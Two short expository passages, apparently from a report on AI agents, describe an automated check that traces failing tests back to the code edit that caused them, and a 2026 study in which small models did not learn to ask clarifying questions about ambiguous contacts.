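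Operators could also learn about effects that no ranking showed them if somebody traced harms back to their causes afterward. An automatic check in *The Helpful Agent Problem* did this with software. When a test failed, the check compared versions of the code to find the edit that caused the failure, which is an automated "but for" test. Because the method starts from a failed test, it finds only harms that somebody thought to test for.

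AI agents do not reliably learn to ask clarifying questions from being corrected. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained several versions of a small model and gave them new tasks in which a request could refer to more than one contact. None of the versions learned to ask which person the user meant. This is consistent with earlier research, which found that models learn to recognize vague requests from examples of good clarifying conversations. Someone therefore has to write examples in which an agent stops and asks, and in doing so decides which effects are worth a question.
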